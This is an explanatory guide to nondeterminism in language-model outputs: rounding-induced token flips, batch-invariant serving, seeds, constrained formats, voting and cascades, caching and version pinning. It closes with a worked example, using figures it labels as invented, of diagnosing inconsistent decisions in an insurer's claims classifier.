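A token flip occurs when rounding changes which token has the highest score. This requires an error larger than the gap between the two highest scores. For small random errors that don't depend on the gap, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the approximation

flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × average change in the gap

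where ρ(0) is the density of gaps near zero, or how common near-ties are. The formula describes errors from compressing a model, but the same reasoning applies to rounding.

If training doubled every gap and left the rounding errors unchanged, ρ(0) and the flip rate would both halve. Near-ties would be rarer, but some would remain. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it divides the scores and their errors by the same number.

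Real flips follow this pattern. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared five models' batched outputs with a repeatable reference. Before the texts diverged, 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens flipped, mostly between leading candidates with similar scores. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of a technique for speeding up text generation, 39.2 percent of divergences began at an exact tie, although only 1.5 percent of all positions had one. Exact ties occur because bfloat16 is coarse. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can store scores only in steps of 0.125.

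Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained small models specifically to widen the gap. Ordinary SFT reduced flips by 22 percent in one test. They then added a penalty to the training loss whenever the gap fell below a chosen margin m:

penalty = max(0, m − gap)

The table compares the two kinds of training on school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with about 500 million parameters.

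| | SFT | SFT with gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Token flips | 197 | 128 |
| Answers that differed between batch sizes | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Median gap at the remaining flips | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The penalty made near-ties less common, but the remaining ones flipped as easily as before. It also made the model less accurate, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems. The researchers used full fine-tuning on models no larger than this one, so the results don't directly measure the effects of LoRA or RLHF.

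Shortening the output can help more than training. If each token had an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing, a one-token decision would come out unchanged 99.5 percent of the time, but a 200-token letter only 37 percent of the time.

### Serving software that fixes the arithmetic

Batch-invariant serving removes this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched it on, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It also slowed generation. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with its first version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

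LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown from deterministic serving to about 34 percent in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In one test, normal serving produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a random seed, which makes answers repeatable above temperature 0. A seed repeats the same draw without making the model more certain. If a model approves a claim with a probability of 70 percent, it may approve the claim every time with one seed and reject it every time with another.

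Support for deterministic inference widened during 2026 but is still incomplete. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation for vLLM, another popular serving program, describes the feature as a beta for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs. The tested models include versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. vLLM also fixes the order of the extra additions that a LoRA adapter requires. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six compatible versions of the attention calculation, one of the steps in which the order of addition matters.

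The slowdown can affect other users too. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto slower code and cut the server's throughput by 56 percent. Methods that slow the server less are appearing. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than batch-invariant serving by controlling the size of the calculations, which lets the server keep its faster code. Chu and colleagues recompute only the tokens with a small gap. In their tests, outputs became repeatable after recomputing 15 to 19 percent of tokens for two ordinary models and about half for a reasoning model.

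Fixing the additions is not enough if other parts of the server vary. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the memory of earlier text also affect what the model computes. The operator must also keep the same hardware and software versions, because a different GPU may round differently.

Customers of a hosted service usually can't control any of this. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs when the seed and all other settings stay the same. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration match.

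### Constrained formats and structured prompts

Software can force an answer into a fixed format by ruling out every token that would break that format. For example, a claims classifier could allow only "approve", "refer" and "reject". This removes variation in format but leaves the relative probabilities of the three decisions unchanged.

In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) used this method to have a model write database queries. All 200 queries had valid syntax, but only about 80 percent returned the correct answer, the same share as before the constraint. A language model wrote most of the test questions, so the accuracy figure is only a rough guide.

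A prompt can also structure how a model makes a decision. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, told models to sort information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. They tested 26 models on Korean-language scenarios about student life. When shown their own earlier answers again, the newer models flipped their decisions 6.9 percent of the time, down from 38.5 percent. Repeated answers also became more alike, and about 45 percent of that gain came from imposing any structure rather than from these particular categories.

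Lee and Park did not test whether the decisions were better. They also kept the inputs the same, so their results don't show that the prompt helps when someone rewords a request.

### Voting and second opinions

Taking the most common of several sampled answers reduces variation from sampling. If a model approves a claim with a probability of 70 percent and otherwise rejects it, two single answers agree 58 percent of the time, while two majority votes, each taken over five answers, agree 73 percent of the time. For a one-token decision, temperature 0 reduces this variation more and needs only one answer instead of five. Voting is more useful when the model reasons at length first, because the single text produced at temperature 0 may not end in the most common decision.

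Jourlin compared voting with a cascade on 500 questions that required combining several facts. In the cascade, the model Phi-4 answered each question five times. If at least four answers agreed, the software accepted the shared answer. Otherwise, it generally turned to a second model, GPT-OSS.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer from Phi-4 | 46.2% |
| Majority of three | 48.2% |
| Majority of five | 49.6% |
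| Second model for a random 45% of questions | 52.4% |
| Second model for the 45% with low agreement | 55.2% |

The cascade scored 5.6 points higher than a five-answer vote. Half of that gain came from using a second model at all, and half from using it on questions where Phi-4's answers disagreed. Three runs of the cascade scored 55.2, 54.6 and 55.2 percent, but the answers to individual questions may still have varied between runs.

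Agreement is also poor evidence of correctness on hard questions. GPT-OSS gave at least four matching answers out of five on 84 of the 181 questions that a smaller fine-tuned model had always missed, but it got only 18 of those 84 right. Jourlin argues that strong agreement signals shared error, because accuracy was higher at medium agreement (23 of 74). But the difference could be due to chance, and accuracy was lowest when agreement was low.

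### Stored answers and pinned versions

Storing an answer is the simplest way to make it repeatable. When the same request arrives again, the software returns the saved answer without running the model. This works whatever caused the variation, but only for exact repeats, unless the software can match differently worded requests about the same case. It also preserves mistakes, so operators need a way to correct stored answers.

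For new requests, operators can pin the model by specifying an exact version instead of an alias. They should also record the adapter, prompt, serving software and hardware, since changing any of these can change the answer. Each OpenAI response includes a "system fingerprint" that identifies the combination of weights and server settings used.

A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider offers it. For example, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on June 2, 2026, that it would remove older image models on December 1. An operator who runs an open model can keep the weights and adapter indefinitely.

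### What each remedy does

The table shows the usual effect of each remedy on the five sources of variation.

| Remedy | Sampling | Wording | Rounding | Training run | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Batch-invariant serving | Leaves, but a seed makes it repeatable | Leaves | Removes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Constrained format (layout only) | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
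| Structured prompt | Can reduce | Untested | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Voting | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Stored answers (exact repeats only) | Removes | Leaves | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Pinned versions | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Removes until retraining | Removes until retirement |
| RLHF | Usually reduces | Unclear | Can reduce | Adds | Leaves |
| LoRA | Depends on the training | Can reduce | Can reduce | Adds | Leaves |

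### Finding the cause in a claims classifier

Suppose an insurer runs an open model that approves, refers or rejects claims. Customers complain that resubmitting or rewording a claim can change the decision. The insurer collects 500 past claims that experienced adjusters have decided, including many borderline cases. It then changes one thing at a time and counts how many decisions differ. The figures below are invented for illustration.

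| Comparison | Source it measures | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim twice, normal settings | Sampling and rounding | 14% |
| Same claim twice, temperature 0 | Rounding | 2% |
| Same claim twice, temperature 0, batch-invariant serving | None (checks the setup) | 0% |
| Original and reworded claim, same settings as the row above | Wording | 9% |
| Old and new model version, same settings | New version | 6% |
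| Two adapters trained with different seeds, same settings | Training run | 5% |

The last row applies only if the insurer trains adapters. Sampling accounts for roughly 12 of the 14 points in the first row. The figures can't be added together, because a borderline claim may change for several reasons. With 500 claims, the margin of error for the wording result is about 2.5 points.

To keep the measurements valid, a person should check that the reworded claims still state the same facts, and the rounding test should use claims of realistic length and normal server traffic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in one model, rounding changed the gap on about 54 percent of tokens when texts were 384 tokens long and batches held 8 or 16 requests, but on none when texts were 512 tokens long.

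The insurer should start with sampling, since it causes the most disagreement and costs almost nothing to fix. Setting the temperature to 0 cuts disagreement on repeated claims from 14 to 2 percent. Saving each decision under its claim number lets the insurer return the same decision when an identical claim is resubmitted. With both fixes in place, batch-invariant serving is worth its cost mainly if auditors need to reproduce past decisions by rerunning the model.

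Next, the insurer could reduce the effect of wording by asking every customer for the same facts, such as the date, cause and amount of the loss, and giving the model only the completed form. It should then repeat the wording test and check accuracy against the adjusters' decisions. If disagreement falls from 9 to 5 percent, for example, some decisions still change with the wording, and the software can refer claims to a person when the two most likely decisions have similar probabilities. The software should not rely on a confidence figure that the model writes in its answer. After Jourlin fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with QLoRA, the model gave a confidence of 0.95 for every answer, right or wrong.

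A LoRA adapter is justified if the remaining disagreement is too high, clearer instructions haven't fixed it, and the insurer has enough reliable decisions to train on. SFT on several wordings of each claim, all paired with the adjuster's decision, would address this disagreement directly. Training on the model's own majority decisions could reinforce its mistakes. RLHF would be less direct than SFT because the adjusters have already supplied the correct decisions, which a reward model could only approximate.

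The insurer should test the adapter on claims it did not train on, and measure the share it decides correctly in every wording. If that share rises and average accuracy doesn't fall, the adapter is worth using. But the last row of the table shows that retraining it with a new seed would change about one decision in 20. The insurer should therefore keep the same adapter until the policy rules or the claims change enough to require a new one, and rerun the 500 claims before switching.
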